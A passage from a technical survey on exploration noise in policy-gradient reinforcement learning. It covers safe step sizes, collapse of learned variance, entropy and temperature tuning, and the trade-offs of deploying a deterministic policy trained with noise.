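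When the error in ĝ is at most half the length of ĝ, ĝ can't point away from the true gradient, and the update raises J by at least ‖ĝ‖²/(8L). This combination of step and batch size gives the largest guaranteed gain per episode. The agent allows update k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), so these probabilities add up to at most δ however long it trains. The gradient shrinks as the agent approaches an optimum, so it needs larger batches.

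The guaranteed gain per episode is ‖ĝ‖⁴/(32Lε²), which is proportional to σ⁴. For the same gradient, cutting σ tenfold reduces this gain by a factor of 10,000, because each update needs 100 times as many episodes and has a hundredth of the guaranteed gain.

The required batches are large even with plenty of noise. With one parameter, ten-step episodes, M = R = σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and a 5% chance of failure for a single update, the formula requires about 39,000 episodes before the agent may change the parameter if ĝ has length 10.

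Each of those episodes contains noisy actions, any of which could be catastrophic. At σ = 0.2, the same update needs about 10 million actions, and if the mean is 1 unit from a ledge, the agent will cross it about three times on average. At σ = 0.15, the update needs 17 million actions, but the chance of any crossing is only about 1 in 4,400, because the risk per action falls much faster than the number of actions grows. Lower noise is therefore still safer if the mean starts in a safe place, although learning takes longer. But if the starting policy is already dangerous, slower learning means the agent follows it for longer.

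Papini and colleagues tested SPG in simulation on two small problems. The first was a one-dimensional linear-quadratic regulator, in which the agent steers a single number towards zero while keeping its actions small. They fixed σ at 1, L was about 200, and the permitted chance of any harmful update was 5%. They compared SPG with AdaBatch, a 2017 method that also adapts its batch size. Expected return rose steadily with both methods in all five runs, but SPG learned faster, largely because its steps were more than 100 times larger in most updates. Doubling SPG's step to 1/L sped up early learning but eventually gave a lower return.

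The second problem was cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Full monotonic improvement would have been very slow, so the experiment used a weaker "milestone" rule, which let performance fall below the best so far by a set fraction. The permitted chance of failure was 20%. Performance never fell below the limit, and looser limits gave faster learning.

They also ran an ordinary policy gradient method on cart-pole with the same step size, a fixed batch of 100 episodes and no guarantee. It showed no significant drops in performance either, which they take as a sign that their settings are still too conservative. The lack of drops also means the experiment can't show that the guarantee prevented any harm. Both experiments kept the noise at a single level, so neither tests how the safe step size depends on the noise.

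### Noise as smoothing of the objective

A single step beside the ledge shows where the 1/σ² comes from. The return is 1 if the foot lands short of the edge and 0 if it lands beyond. Without noise, the expected return jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge, so its slope is undefined there and zero everywhere else. With Gaussian noise, the expected return is Φ(m/σ), where m is the distance from the mean to the edge, and the jump becomes a ramp. Its steepest slope is about 0.4/σ, and its largest curvature is about 0.24/σ². The dependence on σ is therefore a real feature of some problems, not just a result of conservative analysis.

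The width of the ramp also determines how early the robot can learn about the edge. When the mean is 1 unit away, the slope is 0.11 at σ = 0.5, so the gradient moves the robot back from the edge. At σ = 0.05, the slope is about 10⁻⁸⁶. The low-noise robot gets almost no signal until its mean is within about 0.15 units of the edge, where the objective abruptly becomes steep. The high-noise robot learns about the edge earlier, but it does so by falling, which happens on 2.3% of its steps when the mean is 1 unit away.

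Mathematicians call this kind of averaging mollification. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that a Gaussian policy smooths the value of actions exactly as heat spreads through a material, with the policy's variance σ² in the role of time. This smoothing removes fine detail first. If the objective has ripples 1 unit apart, noise with σ = 0.5 shrinks them to 0.7% of their height, while noise with σ = 0.05 leaves them at 95%.

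Chaotic systems, in which small differences between runs grow quickly, have fine detail at every scale. If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and nearby trajectories separate by more than about 1% per step, the expected return of a deterministic policy may have no gradient. Adding noise smooths the return and gives the agent a usable gradient, but the return becomes rough again if the noise is removed.

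Wang and colleagues compare reducing the noise level σ to running the spread of heat backwards, which is an ill-posed problem. An arbitrarily small change to a smoothed objective can turn it into one that no original objective could have produced. This makes it risky to infer how a policy will behave at low noise from how it behaves at high noise. Training need not fail as σ falls, however, because the agent can collect fresh data at each noise level and never has to reconstruct the rough objective from the smooth one.

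They also trained a simulated one-legged hopper to stand, with five runs at each of four noise levels (σ). Training was stable at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.005, the return swung widely from update to update and the hopper failed to learn, while σ = 5 was too much noise. This is direct evidence that learning can be unstable at low noise, but σ didn't need fine tuning because the workable range was at least tenfold.

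Too much smoothing can also destroy a good solution. In another of their tests, a simulated drone with two propellers had to hover level, which requires equal thrust from both. The slightest imbalance flips it, so the best policy is a narrow spike in the objective, which noise averages away. When training started at the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round of updates and never recovered.

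Too little randomness could hinder learning by making the gradient estimate less accurate or the objective rougher. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) isolates the second effect using a 5 × 5 grid, small enough to compute the gradient exactly, with a good reward in one corner and a poorer one in another. Even with no estimation error, about 25% of random starting policies ended at the poorer reward. None did when training included an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, and gradually removed it. Without the bonus, a valley of bad policies separated the two solutions, but adding it created a smooth path between them.

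They then trained policies with fixed noise on three simulated walking and running robots, using large batches to limit estimation error. On Hopper and Walker, the final policies from noisier training scored 2 to 8 times higher than those trained at σ = 0.1 when tested without noise. The best step size was 10 times larger at σ = 1 than at σ = 0.1, whereas the worst-case formula would allow a factor of 100. This suggests that real objectives can roughen more slowly as σ falls than in the formula's worst case, although the formula gives a guaranteed step size, not the best one.

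On HalfCheetah, the third robot, noise made little difference to the curvature, and every noise level led to a similar final score. This may be because, in the standard versions of these tasks, a fall ends the episode for Hopper and Walker but not for HalfCheetah, so its objective has no comparable sharp drop. The researchers did not test this explanation. They also ignored performance during training and had only five runs per setting. Their results explain why learning can go wrong at low noise, but do not show how many accidents that causes.

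Montenegro and colleagues likewise found that intermediate noise worked best. They trained three simulated robots with variances from 0.01 to 100. With action noise, the best deterministic policy came from training with σ² = 1 on Swimmer and σ² = 10 on Hopper and HalfCheetah. These values would be dangerous near a ledge. If the mean were 1 unit from the edge, σ = 1 would send 16% of actions over it. To keep the risk to 1% over a million actions, σ could be no more than 0.18, the limit given in the last section.

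If high noise smooths the objective and low noise restores the detail, it seems natural to start with high noise and reduce it gradually. Montenegro and colleagues describe a 2023 paper by Bolland, Louppe and Ernst that studies policy gradients as "optimization by continuation", in which the agent solves a series of less and less smoothed versions of the problem. They add that there is little theory for such methods, and they leave open whether enough noise can remove poor local optima altogether.

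### Smooth environments and softmax policies

The formula for L requires only that rewards be bounded, so it has to allow for the sharpest possible ledge. Many environments are smoother than that. Montenegro and colleagues show that if the environment and the mean policy are both smooth, L also has a second limit that does not depend on σ, so lowering σ cannot push L above it.

The conditions on the environment are quite strict. Both the reward and the logarithm of the probability of each next state must change smoothly with the action. A ledge in calm air does not meet this requirement, because moving the foot a millimetre can change the probability of falling from 0 to 1. Random gusts that shift the foot by a standard deviation of 0.2 smooth the ledge even for a deterministic policy, and they reduce the largest curvature at σ = 0.05 from about 97 to about 6. But environments with abrupt,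 irreversible failures, where safe exploration matters most, are the least likely to meet the requirement.

Montenegro and colleagues' upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to 1/σ², whether or not the environment is smooth. An agent in a smooth environment can keep its step size as σ falls, but it may still need more episodes per update to estimate the direction of the step accurately.

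Softmax policies, which choose among a fixed set of actions, differ in an important way. Papini and colleagues show that they are smoothing too, with the temperature τ in place of σ:

L = 6M²R / (τ²(1 − γ)²)

Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the safe step just as lowering σ does. But a softmax policy can also become nearly deterministic at a fixed temperature, when one action's value in the exponent becomes much larger than the others, and L then stays the same. With two actions and a single parameter θ, let the probability of the first action be p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ/τ)). The mean square of the score is p(1 − p)/τ². At τ = 1 this is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The typical size of the score thus shrinks as p approaches 1, whereas for a Gaussian policy it grows as σ approaches zero.

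A softmax policy that commits too early usually gets stuck, because it seldom tries the alternative and the gradient becomes very small. This happened to a softmax agent on Ahmed and colleagues' grid, where the poorer solution lay in a flat region. Getting stuck is dangerous only if the agent has settled on unsafe behavior.

The softmax score also has a maximum size, 2M/τ, whereas a Gaussian policy's score has no limit because the policy can draw actions arbitrarily far from the mean. This maximum let Papini and colleagues use a tighter error bound on cart-pole, so they needed smaller batches for the same guarantee.

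### What monotonic improvement allows

Even if SPG works perfectly and no update lowers the expected return, the robot may still become more dangerous. Suppose it currently shuffles cautiously, earning 90 points per episode and never falling. An update gives it a longer stride, which earns 100 points when the robot stays upright and 18 when it falls. If it falls in 5% of episodes, the average is 95.9, so the update counts as an improvement. The average stays above 90 until the robot falls in about 12% of episodes.

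Papini and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the reward records all harm. A designer can in principle meet this assumption for foreseen harm, such as a fall, by adding a penalty to the reward. The penalty has to be about 10,000 points for the agent to reject a policy that earns 10 points more but falls once in a thousand episodes. If the robot otherwise earns 1 point per step, this penalty raises the maximum reward R roughly 10,000-fold. L is proportional to R, so the safe step shrinks by the same factor. The error bound ε is also proportional to R, and the batch size depends on ε². Where falls are so rare that the penalty barely changes the estimated gradient, the agent could need up to 100 million times as many episodes to keep the guarantee.

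The guarantee also applies to the expected return of the noisy policy that the agent uses in training. Near a narrow spike like the drone's, an update can raise the average return over noisy actions while lowering the return of the mean action, which engineers deploy. The guarantee holds only for a fixed σ. If σ changes between updates, J changes too, and the return can fall even if the gradient step is correct. Montenegro and colleagues note that agents commonly learn σ by gradient ascent along with the other policy parameters. Without a positive lower bound on σ, the 1/σ² formula then puts no upper limit on L, so no fixed step size is certain to be safe.

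## What happens when an agent learns its own variance?

So far we have assumed that an engineer chooses σ, but many agents learn it. The usual method is to write σ = e^ω and train ω by gradient ascent together with the parameters of the mean. The exponential keeps σ positive for any ω. It also makes changes to σ proportional, so adding 0.1 to ω raises σ by about 10%, whether σ is 5 or 0.05.

From the Gaussian log-density in the last section, the score with respect to ω is

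((a − μ)/σ)² − 1

This score is positive for actions more than one standard deviation from the mean and negative for closer ones. σ grows if the distant actions earn more than usual and shrinks if they earn less. The mean square of this score is 2 for every σ, so unlike the score for the mean, it doesn't become very large when noise is low. However, the updates tend to shrink σ too early.

### Why σ tends to collapse

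Suppose the best action is 0 and the return from any action a is −a². A Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ then has an expected return of −(μ² + σ²). Noise lowers the expected return by σ² whatever the mean is, so following the gradient always reduces σ, even when the mean is still far from the best action. Nishimori and Parmas (2026) prove in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* that this happens for every strongly convex cost function, meaning one that curves upwards at least as sharply as some parabola.

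The gradient with respect to σ, the policy's standard deviation, measures how slightly more or less noise would change the return while the mean stays fixed. It therefore omits the benefit of discovering a better gait, which comes only through later updates to the mean. Suppose a robot's strides average 30 centimetres, a 60-centimetre stride would earn twice the reward, and anything in between makes it stumble. With σ at 10 centimetres, it tries a stride of 60 centimetres or more about once in 740 steps. The stumbles lower its return, so the gradient update reduces σ, and at 5 centimetres the robot tries such a stride only about once in a billion steps.

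Near a ledge, the same gradient gives some protection because falls lower the return, which leads the agent to reduce σ. But this only works while the robot still falls sometimes. If the mean is 1 unit from the edge, the gradient that lowers ω is about 15,000 times weaker at σ = 0.2 than at σ = 0.5. Yet over a million actions at σ = 0.2, the robot still has a 25% chance of falling at least once.

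In *PPO-CMA* (2018), Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues demonstrated early collapse in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular policy gradient method that takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. On a two-dimensional version of the −a² problem, PPO shrank σ too soon and then made slow progress. They point out that the most impressive results with simulated robots in the original PPO paper used a σ that was lowered on a hand-tuned schedule, not a learned one.

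One way to keep the variance from shrinking too early comes from CMA-ES, an older search method that updates the variance before the mean. Suppose an agent on a constant slope draws actions with σ = 1, keeps the better half and refits its Gaussian to them. The mean moves 0.8 units uphill. If the agent updates the mean first, the spread of the kept actions around that new mean is only 0.6. σ then falls by 40% at every update, and the mean never gets more than about 2 units from its starting point, however long the slope is. Updating the variance first avoids this because the spread around the old mean is still 1, so σ doesn't shrink.

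Hämäläinen and colleagues compared their method with PPO on nine simulated tasks, in 31,500 training runs. Their method did better overall and was less sensitive to its settings. On a scale where the full method scores 1, a stripped-down version scored 0.57. The score rose to 0.71 when the variance was updated first, and to 0.82 when the variance was also trained on data from earlier batches.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) describes a similar problem in agents trained on learned models of their environment. With 60 gradient steps between rounds of data collection, the policy could converge early to a poor solution, perhaps because σ had collapsed before the models were accurate.

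### An objective that looks one update ahead

Papini, Battistello and Restelli (2020), in *Balancing Learning Speed and Stability in Policy Gradient via Adaptive Exploration*, gave ω an objective of its own, which is the return that the agent can expect after its next update of the mean. They call the algorithm Meta-Exploring Policy Gradient (MEPG). It moves the parameters υ of the mean by

υ ← υ + ασ² ∇J/‖∇J‖

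where ∇J is the gradient with respect to υ and α sets the step size. The step always has length ασ², so it shortens as σ falls, as the safe step size does. To a first approximation, the return after the step is

J_next = J + ασ²‖∇J‖

Since σ² = e^(2ω), the gradient of J_next with respect to ω is

∂J/∂ω + 2ασ²‖∇J‖ + ασ² ∂‖∇J‖/∂ω

The term ∂J/∂ω is the ordinary gradient, which measures how noise affects present return, and it usually pushes σ down. The term 2ασ²‖∇J‖ always pushes σ up, because more noise permits a longer step, and it pushes harder when the slope is steeper. The term ασ² ∂‖∇J‖/∂ω pushes σ in whichever direction makes the slope steeper, which can help the agent leave a poor local optimum.

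In the −a² example, the three terms sum to 2σ²(2α|μ| − 1). With α = 0.1, σ grows when the mean is more than 5 units from the best action and shrinks when it is closer, whereas the ordinary gradient always shrinks σ. Beside a ledge, the two added terms favour more noise, partly because noise makes the edge detectable. If the mean is 1 unit from the edge, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, the loss from extra falls still outweighs these two terms by eight to one.

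Papini and colleagues tested MEPG on cart-pole with continuous actions, where the maximum return is 1,000. They compared it with three ordinary policy gradient agents: one with a fixed σ, one that learned σ by gradient ascent, and one that learned σ with an entropy bonus. They started each method at σ = 5 and at σ = 0.5, averaged ten runs, and used the best settings found in a search.

A fixed σ of 5 was too noisy for the best final performance, and a fixed σ of 0.5 explored too little. The agent that learned σ reduced it every time. Its training also tended to diverge, so its step size had to be cut from 0.1 to 0.01, which slowed learning. Adding an entropy bonus kept σ from collapsing and allowed the larger step size, but this agent did not do significantly better than the one with fixed noise. MEPG settled on an intermediate σ from both starting points, learned faster and reached optimal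 performance, though its returns oscillated noticeably. The paper calls this a proof of concept and still considers entropy bonuses the natural choice for most applications because they are simple.

### Alternating updates and a limit on worsening

MEPG has no guarantee against bad updates because the usual guarantees hold only for a fixed σ. A lower bound on σ would solve this, but Papini and colleagues rejected it because it would make the steps needlessly small and prevent the agent from ever becoming deterministic.

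Their second algorithm, Stably Exploring Policy Gradient (SEPG), instead alternates between updating the mean and updating ω, holding the other fixed. On odd-numbered updates, it moves the mean, with a step limit proportional to σ². On even-numbered updates, it moves ω along the gradient of J_next. With the mean fixed, the smoothness constant does not depend on σ.

Each update must satisfy

J(new) − J(old) ≥ C

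If C = 0, this is monotonic improvement. A negative C permits "bounded worsening", a loss of up to |C| per update. When the agent moves along the gradient of J, the largest step that satisfies the rule is

(1/L) · (1 + √(1 − 2LC/‖∇J‖²))

With C = 0 this is 2/L, the limit in the last section, and it grows as C becomes more negative.

The permitted loss matters most for ω, because raising σ usually lowers the return now but speeds up learning later. With C = 0, SEPG's formula gives a step of zero whenever the gradient of J_next would lower J, so the agent can't make this tradeoff. A negative C allows such updates but limits the loss from each. But this limit applies to each update separately, so with C fixed at −10, ten updates in a row could lower the return by 100 points. A designer can prevent this by setting C = J_min − J(old), which keeps the return above a fixed floor. Each of these guarantees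 holds with a chosen probability per update, and only if the batch is large enough.

Papini and colleagues first tested SEPG on a one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem, with batches of 500 episodes and a 20% permitted chance of failure per update. When required to improve monotonically, SEPG lowered σ from 1 and earned more than an older method that has no safe way to change σ. The agent learned faster when its performance only had to stay at or above its starting level, and it reached optimal performance in reasonable time.

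The cart-pole experiments started at σ = 5 and ran SEPG five times for each of three limits, C = −10, −100 and −1,000, without accounting for errors in the estimated gradient. Even so, only a very loose limit gave fast learning. Since the maximum return is 1,000, a limit of −1,000 would let a single update wipe out everything the agent had learned. Returns still oscillated less than with MEPG, presumably because the step sizes come from worst-case bounds and actual losses were much smaller. The limits that would have protected the agent also stopped it from learning in reasonable time.

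### Entropy bonuses and automatic temperature

Entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's actions are. For a one-dimensional Gaussian policy it is

H = log σ + 1.42 = ω + 1.42

An entropy bonus adds τH to the reward, where H is the policy's entropy and the temperature τ sets the bonus's weight. H rises one for one with ω, so for a single decision the bonus adds a constant τ to the gradient on ω, however dangerous the situation. In the −a² example, σ stops shrinking when 2σ² = τ. With τ = 0.1, σ settles at 0.22, even though the best policy has no noise. Montenegro and colleagues left entropy-regularised methods out of their analysis mainly because the agent ends up optimising a different objective.

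The right τ depends on the scale of the rewards. If they were ten times larger, the same τ would leave σ at 0.07. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) therefore let SAC set its own temperature. The designer picks a minimum entropy, and the algorithm maximises return while keeping the average entropy over visited states at or above that minimum. τ rises when the average is too low, which makes the policy more random, and falls when the average is too high.

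*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that SAC's tuning rule in practice makes the minimum entropy a target, holding entropy at that level instead of maximising it above it. A common default is −1 per action dimension. For a Gaussian on a scale from −1 to 1, this corresponds to σ ≈ 0.09, ignoring the function that squeezes SAC's actions into that range.

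The automatic temperature does help with stability. Haarnoja and colleagues trained five agents per algorithm on simulated benchmarks, and SAC matched the other algorithms on easy tasks and beat them on harder ones. DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy with added noise, made no progress on three of the harder tasks. They also trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk in about two hours and 400 episodes. It then handled a slope, wooden blocks and stairs that were not in its training, and they credit this to the noise during training.

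But an entropy target controls how random the actions are, not where they lead, so it is not a safety constraint. For the same σ, a policy whose mean is 0.1 units from a ledge has the same entropy as one whose mean is 1 unit away. The constraint also has no upper limit, because Haarnoja and colleagues expected entropy to stay at the minimum without one. At σ = 0.09, keeping the risk to 1% over a million actions would require a margin of 0.5 units on every action, a quarter of the whole range. People had to reset the Minitaur robot when it fell, and the team added reward penalties for the postures that most often led to falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that safety-critical control may need a more conservative entropy target or a separate safety layer.

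Software usually limits log σ as well, but for numerical reasons. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library, keeps log σ between −20 and 2 in its SAC implementation, so σ can range from about 2 billionths to 7.4. Hämäläinen and colleagues used a floor of σ = 0.01 and a ceiling equal to the full width of the action range, and they say the limits had little effect on convergence. Both ceilings are far too high to prevent accidents. The floor of 0.01 is also far too low to keep steps practical, since it gives a guaranteed step of 0.0000005 with the constants in the last section's table.

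*Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2024) tested automatic temperature tuning on a simulated quadcopter that had to hover at a fixed point. It compared SAC with TD3, a successor to DDPG, and trained each agent for 4 million steps. In all tests the agents flew without exploration noise.

When training flights started within 0.5 metres of the target in each direction, TD3 reached a maximum reward of about 175,000 and SAC about 2,750,000. This gap could reflect tiny differences in precision, because the reward at each step grows without limit as the position error approaches zero. Both agents hovered without lasting error when they started from the corner of the training region. Test flights from outside that region are more informative. TD3 crashed when it started about 0.8 metres off target in both horizontal directions,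 while SAC recovered from 1.5 metres.

They then widened the region so that it extended 2.5 metres to each side. TD3 with added noise of 0.2 improved at first and then got worse, and noise of 0.5 made the decline worse. SAC with a fixed temperature earned little reward. SAC with automatic temperature earned the most and did not decline, unless they added external noise of 0.2. From the corner of the wider region, TD3 crashed and SAC recovered.

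The comparison favours automatic temperature over constant added noise, but the evidence is weak. Mahran and colleagues don't report the number of training runs, and the crashes they describe happened in individual test flights, not during training. They also treat the rising temperature as a sign of rising entropy, although SAC raises the temperature when entropy is below its target.

### A different σ in every state

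A single σ applies the same noise in every state. Many agents, including SAC, instead use a neural network to compute σ(s) for each state. *State-Aware Variational Thompson Sampling for Deep Q-Networks* (2021) illustrates the appeal with Enduro, an Atari racing game. In some positions, anything except driving straight ahead causes a crash, while in others the driver has room to experiment. *Expected Policy Gradients* (2017) derives a rule that adjusts the noise in this way. It makes the policy's covariance proportional to e^H, where H here is the scaled curvature of the estimated value with respect to the action. If the value drops steeply on both sides of the mean, H is strongly negative and the noise almost vanishes. This would suit a narrow path between two ledges, provided the agent's value estimates already account for the ledges.

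σ can stay dangerously large in states the agent rarely visits. Training averages the gradient over visited states, so a rare state has little influence on the network. Its σ may stay near the initial value or be extrapolated from other states. Hämäläinen and colleagues pretrain their policy so that σ starts at half the width of the action range in every state, because enough exploration isn't guaranteed in all states otherwise. With actions between −1 and 1, σ starts at 1, and 31% of actions fall past a boundary 0.5 units from the mean.

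SAC's entropy target doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the average across states. A state that accounts for 1% of visits can have ten times the usual σ if σ is 2.3% lower everywhere else. The states just before a failure are likely to be rare, since a competent agent avoids them. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) warns that a large σ makes an agent more likely to reach distant unknown states, and therefore error states. If σ is even larger in those states, an agent that reaches one is more likely to make further errors.

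*Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) sets the variance in each state to the average of a part shared by all states and a part specific to that state. This is meant to keep updates small, but it also ties the variance in neglected states to the variance elsewhere. The protection is weak because, even if the shared part shrinks to zero, averaging only halves the variance in a neglected state, which lowers σ by 29%.

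### Recent ways of adapting the noise

Nishimori and Parmas prevent early collapse by changing what the agent maximises. Their agent draws M possible actions in a state, scores them with its value estimates and trains on the best score. If value rises at a constant rate in one direction, adding noise to a single action gains nothing on average, but the best of four noisy actions lands on average about one standard deviation (σ) in that direction, so noise helps. They prove that with M ≥ 2 the gradient raises a sufficiently small σ unless the mean is already at a flat point, while the best policy remains deterministic. They tested the method on seven simulated tasks with ten runs each. Agents with M > 1 generally stayed more random than those with M = 1 in six tasks, and their returns across the seven were comparable to SAC's.

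This objective could be dangerous near a ledge. If the mean action is 1 unit from the edge and σ = 1, 16% of actions cross the edge, but all four actions in a set cross it only 0.06% of the time. The risk therefore barely affects the training objective, even though the agent carries out one action at a time and falls 16% of the time.

Other recent methods set the noise according to what the agent knows. *Venture* (2026) trains vision-language-action policies, which control robots using camera images and written instructions. It multiplies a base noise level by a factor between 0.4 and 1.4. The factor is largest when the state is new, the policy performs poorly there and its sampled actions differ widely. It is lower in a familiar state where the policy still fails, because more noise is unlikely to help. The extra noise in unfamiliar states can be dangerous. If a boundary is 5 standard deviations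 away at the base noise level, a factor of 1.4 makes crossing it about 600 times more likely.

Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis tested their uncertainty-driven method, ADEU, on six simulated robot tasks with 15 runs each. They built it on TD3 and compared constant noise with two measures of uncertainty: the novelty of the state and disagreement among several value estimates. Novelty gave a higher average reward than constant noise on all six tasks, for example 1,072 against 345 on Ant. Disagreement did even better on Ant and Humanoid, but worse than constant noise on three other tasks. ADEU's formula keeps the spread of the actions at or above half its maximum, so even a very confident agent keeps exploring.

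They also tested a version that takes safety into account, by cutting the noise in states where the expected cost is high. The agents had to cross a frozen lake of 1,500 by 1,500 squares without entering forbidden ones. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| Exploration method | Mean reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 210 | 0.34 |
| Bonus for novelty | 267 | 0.55 |
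| Optimistic value estimates | 12,605 | 0.10 |
| ADEU, uncertainty only | 59,865 | 0.01 |
| ADEU, expected cost only | 7 | 0.00 |
| ADEU, uncertainty and cost | 19,255 | 0.00 |

The agent that considered only cost was safe because it hardly moved. The agent that combined cost with uncertainty kept violations at zero to two decimal places, but earned about a third of the reward that uncertainty alone achieved. Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis had pretrained all three ADEU agents on a safe policy near the forbidden squares, which gave them a large advantage over the other methods. Low noise keeps an agent close to its current policy, which in this case was already safe near those squares.

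## Can a lower bound on variance coexist with a deterministic final policy?

An agent that learns its own policy standard deviation, σ, tends to shrink it too early. As σ approaches zero, the gradient estimates become erratic and the safe step size shrinks to zero. A simple remedy is to set a lower bound, σ_min, which keeps the agent trying alternatives and limits the smoothness constant, so one step size can be safe for the whole of training. But engineers usually want a deterministic final policy, and an agent with this bound never becomes deterministic. It keeps taking random actions, and causing accidents, long after it has stopped learning from them.

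### What the bound costs

A programmer can impose the bound by clipping σ or by replacing σ = e^ω with σ = σ_min + e^ω. Papini and colleagues rejected such a bound because it leads to small steps and permanent noise.

The steps are small because they must be safe at the lowest σ the agent might reach. With σ_min = 0.05, an agent whose σ is still 0.5 takes steps 100 times smaller than it safely could.

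The permanent noise can have a small or very large effect, depending on the surroundings. When the return is −a², noise with σ = 0.05 lowers it by an average of only 0.0025 points per action. Near a ledge, though, the mean has to stay about 5.6 standard deviations from the edge to keep the risk of falling to 1% over a million actions. With σ_min = 0.1, that distance is 0.56 units, so a path between two ledges must be more than 1.1 units wide for the agent to use it at that level of risk, however well it knows the way. σ_min has to be below the largest safe σ at the narrowest place the agent must pass through, and choosing σ_min to stabilise learning doesn't guarantee this.

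Lingering noise also makes control less precise. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) describes an agent that plans by search and trains a Gaussian policy on the results. The policy's σ rose early in training and stayed high to the end. In testing, the agent's actions changed far more from one step to the next than those of the paper's proposed method.

Some algorithms raise σ without setting a minimum. *FLAG* (2026) fits the policy's variance to a weighted sample of actions. The weights can concentrate on a single action, which drives σ to zero, so the algorithm adds an entropy term. At equilibrium this term multiplies the variance by a constant factor, such as two. A tiny variance remains tiny after this multiplication, so the term protects less well than a true lower bound.

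### Training with noise and deploying without it

One solution is to keep the noise while the agent is learning, then switch it off and deploy only the mean action. Montenegro and colleagues analysed this common practice in 2024. They explain that stochastic policies typically fall short of the reliability, safety and traceability standards that self-driving cars and industrial plants have to meet.

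However, the agent has optimised its return with noise, and the best mean action with noise may not be the best without it. The resulting loss depends on how sensitive the return is to the actions. Suppose that changing every action by a distance x changes the expected return by at most Lx. (L limits how fast the return changes, whereas the smoothness constant limits how fast its gradient changes.) If actions have d dimensions, the average length of the noise vector is at most √d·σ, so switching the noise on or off changes the expected return by at most L√d·σ.

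Now take the best deterministic policy and add noise to it. It loses at most L√d·σ. The policy that the agent has learned does at least as well as this with noise, because it is the best noisy policy. Switching off its noise costs at most another L√d·σ. Therefore

best deterministic return − deployed return ≤ 2L√d·σ

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss is at least 0.28L√d·σ, so no analysis can improve the bound by more than a constant factor. In one dimension, the reward in their problem has a single peak at a = 0, rising with slope L on the left and falling with slope L/2 on the right. The noise is uniform with standard deviation σ. An action to the left of the peak loses twice as much reward as one equally far to the right, so the best noisy policy has its mean at a = σ/√3. When the noise is removed, the policy always takes that mean action, and its reward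 is below the peak by L/2 × σ/√3, or about 0.29Lσ. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the loss is 0.029 points, compared with an upper bound of 0.2.

A designer can therefore set a lower bound on the noise and still end up with a deterministic policy. The guaranteed limit on the resulting loss in return is proportional to σ_min, and it can be large because L grows quickly with the length of the task. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and both the reward and the log-probability of the next state change by at most one unit per unit of action, the paper's formula gives L = 110. Returns in this problem lie between −10 and 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 point with a one-dimensional action, σ can't exceed 0.0045.

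The arrangement also assumes that learning stops at deployment. A robot that must keep adapting to worn joints or new loads still needs exploration noise.

### How many episodes the agent needs

The bound on the deployed loss applies to an agent that has already found the best noisy policy. For the agent to get there by gradient ascent, there must be no poor policy at which the gradient is zero. Montenegro and colleagues assume "weak gradient domination", which means that for every θ

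J* − J(θ) ≤ α‖∇J(θ)‖ + β

where J* is the best achievable return and α and β are constants. If a policy is more than β points below the best, the slope there can't be zero. With β = 0, the objective has no poor local optima. With β = 5, the agent might get stuck, but at most 5 points below the best.

Under this assumption, the agent gets within ε + β of the best noisy policy after a number of episodes of order

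α⁴ × (smoothness constant) × (variance of a one-episode gradient estimate) / ε³

ignoring logarithmic factors. For a fixed σ, halving the error ε takes 8 times as many episodes. But the deployed policy then has an extra loss of up to 3L√d·σ, which more training can't remove. To remove it, the designer must choose a σ proportional to ε. The variance of the gradient estimate grows as 1/σ², so the number of episodes becomes of order ε⁻⁵. If the environment isn't smooth, the smoothness constant may grow as 1/σ² too, and the order becomes ε⁻⁷. Cutting the error from 1 point to 0.1 then takes 10 million times as many episodes, compared with 1,000 times as many when σ is fixed.

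The same analysis covers action-based and parameter-based exploration. The following table omits the common factor α⁴ and uses d_A for the number of action dimensions and d_Θ for the number of policy parameters.

| | Action noise | Parameter noise |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth environment, fixed σ | d_A / (σ²(1 − γ)⁶ε³) | d_Θ / (σ²(1 − γ)⁵ε³) |
| Smooth environment, σ proportional to ε | d_A² / ((1 − γ)¹⁰ε⁵) | d_Θ² / ((1 − γ)⁹ε⁵) |
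| No smoothness, fixed σ | d_A² / (σ⁴(1 − γ)⁵ε³) | d_Θ² / (σ⁴(1 − γ)⁴ε³) |
| No smoothness, σ proportional to ε | d_A⁴ / ((1 − γ)¹³ε⁷) | d_Θ⁴ / ((1 − γ)¹²ε⁷) |

Long tasks are worse for action noise, because the agent draws it at every step, and large policies are worse for parameter noise. For a fixed σ in a smooth environment, the comparison is between d_A/(1 − γ) for action noise and d_Θ for parameter noise, and the smaller value is better. With γ = 0.99, a robot with 12 joints and 10,000 policy parameters gives 1,200 against 10,000, which favours action noise. Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with 2 joints and 16 policy parameters, gives 200 against 16, which favours parameter noise. In the 2024 experiments, parameter noise produced the better deployed policy on Swimmer, while action noise did better on Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the policies had more parameters and the episodes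 were shorter.

With both kinds of exploration noise, the variance of the gradient estimate grows as σ shrinks. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) recounts a 2011 result by Zhao and colleagues, who assumed bounded states and rewards and proved upper and lower bounds of order 1/σ² on this variance in both cases.

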